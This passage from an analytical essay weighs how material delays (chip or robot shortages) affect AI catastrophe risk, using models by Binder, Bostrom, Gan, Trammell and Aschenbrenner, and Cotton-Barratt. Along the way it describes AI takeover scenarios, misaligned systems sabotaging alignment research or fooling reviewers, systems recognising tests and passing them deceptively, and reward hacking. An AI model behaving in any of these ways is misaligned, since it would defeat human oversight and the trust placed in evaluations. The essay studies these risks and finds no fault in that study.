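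Arnold doesn't think this requires cruelty. In the video game Factorio, the player builds factories on a planet with native creatures. Arnold tried hard not to harm them but kept finding them in the way of iron and oil. The people who ran real empires faced the same temptation and often gave in, even though they had ordinary human values.

The timing depends a lot on how fast industry can grow. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, and the Earth receives nearly 9,000 times as much from the Sun. Power use would have to double about 13 times to reach that amount, and about 44 times to reach the Sun's entire output. That would take 26 and 88 years if it doubled every two years, or 130 and 440 years if it doubled every ten. Slow industrial growth could therefore stretch Arnold's timeline from decades to centuries, but it wouldn't change the rest of the argument.

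The conclusion depends most on the assumption that nobody can restrain the fastest expanders. It depends much less on how nice the first systems are, because competition would wear the niceness away. Imperfect alignment matters mainly because a superintelligent system that people could trust might do the restraining. Arnold accepts that AI systems might solve the problem by agreeing among themselves to stop competing. But they would have to agree while the systems that still cared about people were dominant. If they thought hundreds of times faster than people do, a year's delay could give their values the equivalent of centuries to drift.

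The argument also depends on expansion overcoming defence. One commenter pointed out that if people could defend a region of space against any attacker, they could lose the rest of the universe without going extinct. Another questioned the assumption about alignment, because AI systems might turn out to be aligned even if nobody ever had a method that justified confidence in them. A third thought Arnold could make the argument without evolution, since a few people controlling very powerful AI might treat everyone else as empires treated their colonies. Arnold admits to being very uncertain about all this, but considers 80 years very unrealistic and the favourable assumptions too generous.

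### Property, aligned AI and resistance

One reply is that people would still own property even if nobody needed their work. Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, defends this view in the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). The other 49 American states have the votes to change the constitution and seize everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. Assadi argues that they don't because people everywhere would then worry that they might be next. AI systems with property of their own might leave human property alone for the same reason. Each generation of AI can expect newer ones to make it obsolete, so it has an interest in opposing any rule that lets the productive take from the idle.

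The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could take property only from those who do nothing useful and keep everyone else's safe. Assadi answered that every AI system may become useless one day. But a rule for taking property doesn't have to depend on usefulness. The United States took land from Native Americans for more than a century while settlers' property remained fairly secure. The settlers had no reason to think they would be next, and AI systems might have no reason to either if the rule applied only to people.

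People can also own something without controlling it. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend them. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI*, which considers how to share wealth once AI can do the work people do, notes that a basic income gives citizens very limited control over the capital that pays for it.

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Davidson relies more on AI being aligned than on AI systems respecting property. Davidson argues that people would keep their capital and that AI could invest it for them, warn them when they were losing influence and help them coordinate. If AI systems earned significant wages, governments could tax away more than half of that income. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose power while truthful advisers were warning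 them. Davidson thinks that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining nearly all of it or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

This is a good answer to the claim that gradual disempowerment would leave no human in charge. But everyone outside the few dozen might still have as little influence as they would in a world run by machines.

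Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues' argument reply that it matters whom the AI serves. A government's AI might serve the institution rather than any person in it, just as officials do now. Defenders also imagine two rival groups, one that tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible and another that adds that people must stay in charge. The first group wins, and the people in it lose control. But this outcome follows only if keeping people in charge puts a group at a serious disadvantage. Owners might lose very little speed if they let AI make every business decision and kept only the profits and the right to replace the AI.

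Davidson also doubts that AI could remain slightly misaligned for decades, because people could have millions of AIs research the problem. Either these AIs are aligned enough to make progress, which produces better-aligned AI and more progress, or they are so misaligned that they sabotage the work, which makes the danger an ordinary takeover. Davidson concedes a possible middle case, in which companies sell AI that flatters its users because truthful AI makes the companies look bad. People might then lose influence without hearing a convincing warning.

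Resistance could also change the outcome. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes each loss worse but omit the feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight, which has seldom happened during upheavals of this size. The objection is sound, and the overthrow of Charles I and James II supports it. But people could lose such a fight, and they are more likely to win while they still have jobs and can strike.

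Forecasts that run decades ahead have a poor record. One of Arnold's commenters imagined somebody in 1712 seeing an early steam engine and trying to plan for everything that would follow. That person might have foreseen trains but not nuclear weapons or the internet. In 1983 the economist Leontief, whose tables Binder uses, compared workers to the horses that engines had replaced, but American employment grew by more than half over the next four decades. This record is a reason to distrust both Arnold's 10 to 80 years and any certainty that people will keep control.

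### When slowness helps and when it hides the loss

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, because people will understand the problem better once it starts and will have powerful AI to help. Other researchers think the time to prepare is now, according to CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). Waiting is reasonable if people will notice the loss of control and still be able to reverse it. A slow loss makes one of these more likely and the other less likely.

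A material constraint can make the outcome worse, because a slower loss of influence is harder to notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose influence starts at 1 and falls by 6 percent a year, and voters rebel if they lose more than a fifth of it within a four-year term. They lose 22 percent in the first term, so they rebel. Now suppose a shortage of robots halves the decline to 3 percent a year. Voters lose 11 percent each term and never rebel, and after 76 years they have lost 90 percent of their influence.

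Governments may have the same difficulty. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how they could keep responding to visible emergencies, such as the collapse of an industry, without addressing the slow decline. Elections would continue for thirty years, but representatives would increasingly just approve what AI recommended.

The voters in the example go wrong because they compare each term only with the one before. If they compared their influence with its original level, they would rebel in the eighth year of the slow decline, four years later than in the fast one, which would give them more time to prepare. They would still have almost 80 percent of their influence when they acted. To make that comparison, people would need figures that go back to the start of the decline, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, the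 number of people an army needs, or how often officials overrule the AI that advises them.

People would also have to act while institutions still needed them. If robots can't yet rewire a building, electricians can strike for a share in owning the robots. Slow robotics might give them twenty years to do that. If they wait until robots can do the job, they can still ask for a share, but a strike will no longer give them leverage.

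## How delay changes the risk in a simple model

Extra years help people avoid an AI catastrophe if they use the time to make AI safer, but other disasters can happen while they wait. Several simple models compare these effects, using a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

*State risk* is danger that accumulates for as long as a vulnerable situation lasts. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2060 than by 2050 because there are ten more years in which it could happen. *Transition risk*, which Bostrom calls step risk, is danger that people face once, when they move from one situation to another. Switching on the first superintelligent system would be a transition risk. Waiting adds to every state risk, but it lowers a transition risk only if people prepare in the meantime.

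### When waiting pays

Binder's short 2021 model of when to build superintelligence combines the two kinds of risk. In the model, people can build the system at any time. If it is aligned, humanity goes on to achieve its full potential, and if it isn't, humanity goes extinct. Until people build it, something else might wipe them out, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic.

Let *b* be the *background hazard*, the yearly rate at which other disasters would end humanity, and let *A*(*t*) be the chance that a system built after *t* years is aligned. Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−*bt*), so

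chance of a good outcome = e^(−*bt*) × *A*(*t*)

Waiting slightly longer shrinks the first factor at the proportional rate *b* and raises the second at the rate *A*′(*t*)/*A*(*t*), where *A*′(*t*) is the yearly increase in the chance of alignment. Waiting therefore improves the outcome only while

*A*′(*t*)/*A*(*t*) > *b*

Suppose the chance of alignment is 50 percent and rises by one percentage point a year. That is a proportional gain of 2 percent a year, so waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard is below 2 percent a year. Bostrom (2026) likewise says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard.

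If the background hazard never drops below some fixed level, people who wait forever are certain to die out, so under this rule they should eventually take the gamble, however bad the odds are.

### A delay of five years

Material constraints impose a delay that nobody chose. If it lasts *D* years, and safety work reduces the danger at a steady rate, Binder's model gives

chance of a good outcome = e^(−*bD*) × (1 − *r* × e^(−*sD*))

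Here *r* is the starting risk, the chance that a system built today would be misaligned and cause a catastrophe. The yearly rate of safety progress is *s*. If *s* is 10 percent, the risk after one year is about 90 percent of what it was. The background hazard is still *b*, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

This example uses a starting risk of 50 percent, a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and a delay of five years. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) also uses 0.1 percent for today's yearly risk of a human-caused existential catastrophe, to match an often-cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern.

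With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the delay raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 percent to 69.3 percent (0.995 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.607)). The table also shows results for slower progress and for a much higher background hazard.

| Safety progress per year | Good outcome, background hazard 0.1% a year | Good outcome, background hazard 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.3% | 63.0% |
| 2% | 54.5% | 49.5% |
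| None | 49.8% | 45.2% |

At the lower hazard, the delay adds about 19 percentage points if safety progress is 10 percent a year and about 4.5 points if it is 2 percent. If there is no progress, the delay subtracts about a quarter of a point. A shortage of chips or robots enters the formula only through *D*, and a larger *D* does not reduce the risk when *s* is zero. Any benefit from the delay therefore depends on whether alignment research can use the extra time to make progress on safety.

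The higher hazard may be realistic, because the world could become more dangerous shortly before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom suggests that AI systems just short of that level might help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. In that case, waiting would add more risk than slow safety progress removes.

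Delay also helps more when the starting risk from AI is higher. In this model, a short delay helps only if *s* is greater than *b* × (1 − *r*)/*r*. With a background hazard (*b*) of 0.1 percent, safety progress (*s*) has to exceed 0.1 percent a year if the starting risk (*r*) is 50 percent, 0.9 percent if it is 10 percent, and 9.9 percent if it is 1 percent.

Under these assumptions, people would choose to wait much longer than five years. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is 39 years, which would bring the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. The remaining risk at launch would be about 1 percent, since the model puts the acceptable risk at *b*/(*s* + *b*).

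Binder points out that a government fearing for its own survival might accept far more risk than that. If it put its background hazard at 1 percent a year, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent. A safety technique that cut the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could then backfire by persuading the government to launch immediately, when humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

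### When AI arrives in stages

Binder treats the arrival of superintelligence as a single event, but companies release a series of ever more capable systems, and each could be dangerous while it is in use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) therefore includes both kinds of risk at every level of capability. The system already in use creates a state risk, which grows with each month spent at that level. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates a transition risk, which depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

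Gan's numbers come from the judgement of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan assumes that state and transition risk contribute equally, so there is a 50 percent chance of surviving each and a 25 percent chance of surviving both.

Suppose safety research achieves nothing and a chip shortage doubles the time spent at every level. People still face one coin flip for transition risk, but they now face two for state risk. Their chance of surviving falls from one in four to one in eight, so the delay raises the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 87.5 percent.

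If safety research does work, an extra month at the current level has a benefit and a cost:

value of a month = *m* × (danger still ahead) − (danger of the current system)

Danger here means cumulative hazard, which adds up over time like the background hazard in Binder's model, and *m* is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes. At the start of Gan's takeoff, *m* is about 0.086 and the danger ahead is 1.386, so the research done in an extra month removes about 0.119. The current system adds only 0.002 during that month, which leaves a net reduction of about 0.117. Shortly before month 16, an extra month starts to increase the total danger, because the current system is by then very dangerous and little later danger is left for research to reduce.

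The value of *m* comes from Gan's assumption that a year's pause at the beginning would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, not from measurement. The pattern still matters for material constraints, because three-quarters of the danger in this scenario falls in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. A shortage that began only then would keep people at the most dangerous levels for longer, when they had the least to gain from waiting.

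In Gan's model, a deliberate one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, and the company then uses it to pass quickly through the later, more dangerous levels. A company that waits because it can't get chips doesn't build up this extra computing power. A deliberate pause could also lose its advantage if moving faster makes each step more dangerous.

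### Why safety work might speed up late

Binder assumes that safety progresses at a steady rate, which is a simplification. Bostrom expects the rate to jump once people have built a system that could be deployed as superintelligence. Before then, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and they don't know which design will matter. Afterwards they can run the real system under restrictions, raise its abilities slowly while looking for failures, adjust it directly and use it to help with the research.

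Bostrom imagines very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. Researchers then advance at roughly their old pace for several years, after which progress becomes very slow because they have already solved the easier problems. Suppose safety progress is 10 percent a year before the system exists and 70 percent in the first year afterwards. One more year before the system exists would cut a 50 percent risk to 45 percent, while a year with the finished system would cut it to 25 percent.

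Bostrom therefore advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

The advice depends heavily on when the danger arises. Bostrom puts most of the danger from AI at the moment of deployment, so hurrying to build the system does much less harm than in Gan's model. Gan also tested when a year's pause would work best if safety research became three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. The best time was still the beginning, because knowledge gained early protects people at every later stage. It moved to month nine only when half of the early knowledge also became useless by the end. Even then, waiting until month nine lowered the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

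Bostrom's recommendations weigh only the lives of people who already exist, which shortens the recommended wait considerably. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay is 9.4 years in the basic model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compared with almost 40 in Binder's. The wait is shorter because people alive today die at about 2.5 percent a year, and Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence could extend their lives enormously. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the recommendations leave out future generations and the question of consent.

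### A fixed delay and one that responds to tests

People who have a finished system can also test it and use the results to decide how long to wait. Bostrom models this with seven equally likely values for the system's starting risk, from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time they cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with an 80 percent risk fails 80 percent of the time.

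The seven starting risks average 50 percent. If researchers ran even one such crude test before making any improvements, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk to about 20 percent and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. The best policy in Bostrom's model is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones.

A fixed delay can't be adjusted to a system's risk. Suppose half of all possible systems start with a 5 percent risk and half with an 80 percent risk, and safety progress is 30 percent a year. If people wait two years in either case, the average risk at launch is 23 percent. If a perfect test shows which kind of system they have, they can launch a safer one at once and wait four years to launch a riskier one. The average wait is still two years, but the average risk falls to 15 percent.

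A material constraint resembles the fixed delay. A shortage of robots ends when factories have made enough of them, whether or not the AI system has passed its tests. The shortage could give people time to run the tests, but they would have to impose any further delay themselves. Bostrom similarly argues that testing during a deliberate pause is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

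### Scarce chips and scarce robots

Bostrom doesn't apply the model to different material constraints, but it suggests that the timing of the delay matters. Scarce chips delay capable AI, which gives researchers more time with weaker systems. Scarce robots give researchers time after capable AI arrives, when they can study the real system while it still depends on human labour. If safety work speeds up at that point, a year gained from scarce robots is worth more than a year gained from scarce chips.

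The comparison somewhat understates the value of limits on chips, though. In Bostrom's model, people hold the finished system back while they study it. A shortage of robots wouldn't stop a company from releasing the system to millions of users on the first day, or stop the system from breaking into computers and persuading people to help it. Researchers might learn faster during that year, but they would also be living with a more dangerous system.

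The earlier rates of safety progress show roughly how much danger would cancel the advantage. If the risk starts at 50 percent, a year of scarce chips with 10 percent safety progress raises the chance of a good outcome to about 55 percent. A year of scarce robots with 70 percent progress would raise it to 75 percent if nothing went wrong during the year. The robot year is still better if the chance of catastrophe during it is below about 27 percent, but above about 33 percent it is worse than no delay.

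These figures also assume that the year ends before the point of no return, while people can still replace or repair the system. A year gained from scarce chips meets this assumption, although the scarcity could slow safety research too.

### The argument that slower growth raises total risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They begin with state risk, where the danger each year depends on the level of technology. Suppose the world has to cross a dangerous range of levels before it reaches a safe one. If the crossing takes 50 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 percent. At half the speed, the crossing takes 100 years and the chance rises to 18 percent. If technology stops advancing halfway, people face the hazard forever and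 a catastrophe is certain.

For the same reason, going back to an earlier, apparently safer level of technology wouldn't help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs again.

The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the hazard could fall because people become more willing to pay for safety as they get richer, since extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In their model, risk first rises with technology and later falls as people spend more on reducing it. It falls fast enough to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks quickly enough as people get richer.

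The effect is small at the hazard they assume for today. In their worked example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, ten years with no technological progress would lower it by about as much. If safety progress is 10 percent a year, Binder's formula gives a gain of 19 percentage points from a five-year delay. A slowdown would do much harm only if the yearly hazard were far higher than 0.1 percent or the slowdown lasted for generations.

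Whether slowing down raises or lowers transition risk depends on how danger changes with speed. Suppose the danger per year is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*. Halving the speed doubles the time each advance takes, so the total danger of that advance is multiplied by 2^(1−*ζ*). If *ζ* is 1, the total stays the same, as in Gan's model. If *ζ* is 2, because rushed developers make more mistakes, halving the speed halves the total danger. If *ζ* is below 1, slowing down raises the total danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can make faster progress safer in more of these cases, but they consider the overall effect on transition risk ambiguous.

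Much of the disagreement with Binder is about what makes safety improve. In Binder's model, safety improves with each passing year, so slower AI progress gives safety work time to catch up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly assume that safety comes from better technology and greater wealth, so slower growth delays the protection along with the danger. They acknowledge that the result can reverse, and give an example in which protective measures improve over time regardless of technology. In that example, faster technological progress makes catastrophe certain when humanity could otherwise have survived. Alignment research probably fits both assumptions in part, since some of it needs only time to think and some needs more capable systems.

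The result also applies to speeding up or slowing down all technologies together. A chip shortage that slows AI but barely affects vaccine research could reduce the danger without delaying much of the protection. A general energy shortage would be closer to the case in the model, because it would slow everything.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case is strongest if governments respond well to the risk. They accept that slower technological progress could be safer if policy fails badly enough and for long enough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one way such a failure could happen with AI. If people fix the values of powerful AI systems before realising that economic growth raises the risk of extinction, the systems may underestimate the danger, and a richer society may never spend more on safety even though it could afford to.

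### What the models leave out

Binder's formula assumes that the rate of safety progress is known, but it is the input people know least about. Suppose the rate is either 10 percent a year or zero. With a 50 percent starting risk and a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a five-year delay is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1.3 percent chance of the faster rate, because a delay without safety progress adds little risk. With a background hazard of 2 percent, the chance has to be at least 27 percent.

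Even if people expect safety work to succeed, they can't tell in advance how long it will take. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the danger below about 5 percent a month, which would require making the final system about 57 times safer than it would be without safety research. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, this would take at least 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and at least 34 months if research were half as productive. Nobody has measured which level of productivity is closer to the truth.

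Competition can also make a delay increase risk. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, some rules that slow the leading country lower its own risk but raise the world's, because a rival that doesn't slow down can catch up just when AI is most dangerous.

The formulas also treat disasters as random events, like asteroid strikes. But a misaligned AI system could use a five-year delay to prepare, so the starting risk could rise during the wait instead of falling. Bostrom's tests have the same problem because they depend on dangerous systems usually failing. A system that recognised the tests and behaved well during them could pass every time. Its first pass would lower the researchers' estimate of the risk from 50 to 20 percent without making the system any safer, and a policy of launching after good results would then lead to its early release.

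## Whether alignment research can use the extra time

In Binder's formula, a delay helps only if safety work makes progress. Anyone who expects a delay to prevent a catastrophe therefore needs a reason to think that researchers will use the time to find and fix the faults in AI systems.

### Faults that nobody notices

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a slow takeoff does little to make alignment easier, using the example of shopping for an air conditioner. The best-rated new one on Amazon was a portable model with 4.7 stars out of five. It takes in air from the room, cools part of it, and uses the rest to carry heat out of the window through a hose. Outdoor air then leaks into the house to replace the expelled air, which undoes some of the cooling on a hot day. A two-hose model avoids this by using outdoor air to carry the heat away. Wentworth found no review that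 mentioned the leak. In a follow-up post, *Preregistration*, he explained that people notice the cool air from the machine but don't blame it for hot air elsewhere in the house.

Wentworth concluded that companies fix the faults their customers can see and leave the rest, and that time alone doesn't make hidden faults visible. AI developers collect people's judgements of what a system does and train it to do more of what those people like. This removes behaviour people recognise as bad, but it also rewards behaviour that only looks good, and a more capable system will be better at producing such behaviour. On this argument, a slower takeoff allows more trial and error, but that solves only the problems that were already easy.

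The air conditioner example is less clear-cut than it first seemed. Paul Christiano estimated that having only one hose reduced the machine's efficiency by 25 to 30 percent. Wentworth thought that was far too low, and after a long argument they agreed on about 40 percent. But specialists already knew about the leak, and the US Department of Energy's efficiency rating accounts for it, although the test gives most weight to mild days. Alignment researchers are more like those specialists than like shoppers, because their job is to look for faults, so the example is a better guide to what the public will miss than to what researchers will miss.

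Wentworth made the argument more precise in the comments, using invented numbers. In his example, a group can only ever find 80 percent of a system's problems, because its members don't know what to ask to find the rest. It finds half of the findable problems in the first week, half of the remaining ones in the next two weeks, half of those still left in the next four, and so on. After 127 weeks it has found 79.4 percent of all the problems, and another decade would add almost nothing.

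Tom Davidson replied that failure is certain in this example, so extra time doesn't help. A delay is worth having if there is some chance that people can find every fatal problem and that the extra time exposes the last one. Wentworth answered that it would take a miracle for every fatal problem to be findable.

The more fatal problems there are, the less likely it is that people have found them all. The table gives this chance, applying Wentworth's percentages to each problem independently.

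| Fatal problems | After 1 week | After 31 weeks | After 127 weeks | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

If there are five fatal problems, the first two and a half years are very valuable and all later time adds about one percentage point. If there are twenty, Wentworth is right that waiting for problems to show up is close to useless. Nobody knows the true number. Davidson's reply shows that delay has some value unless an unfindable fatal problem is certain to exist, but Wentworth's argument shows that delay doesn't guarantee a fix and can stop helping early.

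The numbers also hold only if the group never learns to ask new questions. Wentworth thinks people notice most problems within minutes or not at all. Another commenter, Ege Erdil, objected that people can narrow down the source of a problem long before they understand it. The Romans didn't know how malaria spreads, but they connected it with bad air.

Wentworth accepts that time helps with one kind of work, building mathematical tools that reveal what happens inside an AI system. If he is right, a ten-year delay could help a great deal, provided researchers spend it on those tools rather than on more testing and patching.

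### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Researchers who know what to look for still don't know how much work a solution will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple way to think about such problems. Assume that a problem has a fixed difficulty. Work below that amount achieves nothing, and work that reaches it solves the problem completely. If people can't even guess the order of magnitude, it is reasonable to treat every doubling of the total work as equally likely to be the one that succeeds. Then

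chance of success by the time total work reaches *z* = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

Here *x* is the least work that could be enough and *y* is the most that could be necessary.

Suppose alignment will take between one and 10,000 times the work already done, with each of the four orders of magnitude equally likely. Doubling the total work then gives a chance of success of log 2/log 10,000, or about 7.5 percent, and increasing it tenfold gives 25 percent. This distribution passes Cotton-Barratt's rough test for not knowing the order of magnitude, which is that no tenfold range should hold more than about 30 percent of the probability.

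The benefit of a delay then depends on how much it multiplies the total work done, which grows slowly if the field stays the same size. If the work so far amounts to ten years at the field's present size, five more years at that size multiply it by 1.5, which gives a 4.4 percent chance of success. If the total grows by 30 percent a year instead, five years multiply it by 3.7 and the chance is 14 percent. Each additional year also adds less if the field never grows, with the first adding about 1 percentage point and the eleventh about half a point. Binder's formula assumes that safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, so it overstates the benefit of a long delay if the workforce stays the same size.

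If total work increases tenfold without success, the easiest quarter of the possibilities is ruled out, and the remaining possibilities span three orders of magnitude. The next tenfold increase then has a one-in-three chance of success.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares work on AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives in the five decades after that. A later arrival leaves time for much more total work, so each extra year of a researcher's time adds less. Using median estimates from colleagues, the paper found work aimed at early AI about three times as valuable, even though the colleagues thought early AI only about a fifth as likely as later AI. A second calculation, which assumed that work done now attracts more work later, favoured the late scenario by about half. The estimates varied widely, but the comparison gives researchers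 who expect a chip shortage a reason not to postpone their work, since AI could arrive before they have done enough if the shortage never comes.

Alignment may also consist of several problems. Cotton-Barratt extends the logarithmic rule to whole fields of research, where each doubling of effort brings a similar benefit. The rule suits fields where solving half the problems brings half the benefit, but a single unsolved problem in alignment could be fatal. Suppose there are three independent problems, each with a 50 percent chance of being solved. The chance of solving all three is 12.5 percent. If doubling the work adds 7.5 percentage points to each, that chance rises to only 19 percent.

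The rule assumes that people recognise a solution when they have one. Fusion engineers can measure how much power a reactor produces, but alignment researchers might get the same test results from an aligned system and from a misaligned one that has learned to pass their tests. They could then stop working too early, however much time they had.

### Whether AI can supply the work

AI could multiply the total amount of alignment research far faster than hiring can. The research needs chips and electricity but hardly any robots, so AI systems could do it while factories were still under construction. In Binder's more realistic cases, energy production takes at least four years to double after full automation. If AI gave the field a hundred times its present labour for those four years, without any extra chips, research would go nearly 13 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. If the work so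 far again amounts to ten years at the present pace, the total would grow about sixfold, which gives roughly a 20 percent chance of success. Four years at the present pace would give less than 4 percent.

AI doesn't yet supply labour on that scale everywhere. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI is automating some components, but people remain involved. METR found much faster progress at Anthropic. Alignment may also be harder to automate than other AI research, because improvements in capability are usually easier to measure than improvements in safety.

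Supporters of AI-assisted alignment hope that each generation of models can help align the next. They argue that checking research is much easier than doing it, and that the assistants need not be more dangerous than models people already use. A slow, continuous takeoff suits this plan because each new model is only a little more capable than the models that helped align it.

But the same AI labour can make AI more capable. Wentworth expects AI to become able to do the hard parts of alignment research at roughly the same time as AI research in general, because the two are technically similar. By then, he thinks, AI would already be improving itself very rapidly. Davidson gives several reasons for doubt. AI might automate half of alignment research and half of capability research before self-improvement becomes that fast, or it might be better at alignment than at capability research. A leading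 project could also choose to use its AI for alignment research, and such rapid self-improvement might need more computing power than some alignment work does.

Davidson's point about computing power is the most relevant to material constraints. Greenblatt's formula implies that halving the supply of chips slows AI research by about 27 percent. If alignment research depends on chips half as strongly, it slows by only about 14 percent, so a chip shortage would favour alignment research. Theoretical alignment work might depend on chips that weakly, but experiments on large models would not. A shortage of robots would slow neither AI research nor alignment research, and AI could become far more capable before the factories were finished.

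An AI system that is not yet aligned may also be a poor research assistant. It could sabotage the research or produce incorrect work that convinces its human reviewers, as some systems have learned to do from human feedback. People seldom check a calculator's answers because they make more mistakes than it does. They would probably also miss a subtle error from an AI researcher that had been right the last thousand times. METR's investigators faced a version of this problem when they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack it had taken part in.

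Some work is safer to hand over because people can check the result without trusting whoever produced it. Software can verify every step of a mathematical proof, for example, but not whether the theorem captures what people mean by a safe system. Somebody has to judge that before relying on the proof.

Working in stages gives errors more chances to pass from one generation to the next. If each of ten generations has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the sequence succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Dividing it into twenty smaller steps, each with a 5 percent chance of failure, makes almost no difference. If each of the twenty steps instead has a 2.5 percent chance of failure, the sequence succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Slow progress therefore makes this plan safer only if halving the size of a step cuts its chance of failure by more than half.

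### Where the safety tax peaks

The *safety tax* is the extra work and money it takes to build a system safely rather than just build it. Cotton-Barratt has suggested treating it as a function of capability, because a technology may need very different amounts of safety work at different stages. Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can keep using them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. In computer security, by contrast, new software brings new weaknesses, so defenders have to keep doing new work.

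Many technologies probably combine the two. The tax starts low because an early, weak version can't do much harm. It rises as the technology becomes dangerous and people still have to work out how to control it, then falls to the cost of routine precautions once they have. The peak matters most, because a company or country that can afford the average tax may still be unable to pay the highest one. A peak of 0.1 percent of capabilities spending would cause little trouble, while a peak of a thousand times capabilities spending would require extraordinary cooperation. A sudden peak is also harder to prepare for than a gradual one.

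Cotton-Barratt expects the risk from AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as capable as people at research and planning would struggle to build an independent power base or run a leading AI laboratory of their own. They could try to steer a company from within, but the company would have far more resources and could look for signs of this. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory of alignment, and people will know more about which designs are dangerous and should find it easier to agree on precautions.

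AI may become superhuman in some fields before others. Developers may automate capability research before safety research because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Good safety research may also require philosophical judgement that AI systems acquire later.

Such a gap can raise the tax sharply. Suppose a company has 90 people working on capabilities and 10 on safety, and that this ratio is just enough to stay safe. AI then makes the capability researchers ten times as productive and the safety researchers only three times. To restore the old balance of output, the company has to move 17 people from capabilities to safety, leaving 73 and 27. The tax rises from 11 percent to 37 percent, even though each advance requires the same amount of safety work as before. If AI helped safety research more than capabilities research, the tax would fall.

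Cotton-Barratt is not very confident about where the peak lies, and there are reasons to doubt both sides of it. Karnofsky argues that hundreds of millions of human-level systems could be dangerous together, even if a single one isn't. Past the peak, the tax falls only if the earlier systems really solved the theory. If they were misaligned, or their solutions only looked good, strongly superintelligent systems would be more dangerous than earlier ones, and the tax would keep rising.

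If the peak is where Cotton-Barratt puts it, a delay helps most when it holds AI below that level while methods improve. Suppose people have put 100 units of effort into capabilities and 15 into safety, which is enough for now, but the next level requires 60 units of safety work. At five units a year, the remaining 45 would take nine years, or three if AI assistants tripled the output of safety research. A chip shortage could provide that time if it stopped developers from training the next level of system and left safety research running, but in practice it would slow both.

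Such a delay would probably help most just before the danger peaks, when existing systems would be capable enough to help with research and to resemble the dangerous ones. If a shortage began years earlier, researchers would learn less from the systems they had. If it began at the peak, people would keep living with the most dangerous systems, as in Gan's model. A well-timed shortage would be luck, though, because the timing of material constraints doesn't depend on what safety research needs.

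A shortage of robots doesn't keep AI below the level of capability where risk peaks, because systems can become superintelligent at research and planning without robots. The shortage might lower the peak risk somewhat by making extinction harder to cause, but it would do much less to prevent a takeover.

### Fixed or only hidden

Models sometimes learn *reward hacking*, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so developers can look for hacks in that reasoning as well as in the finished work.

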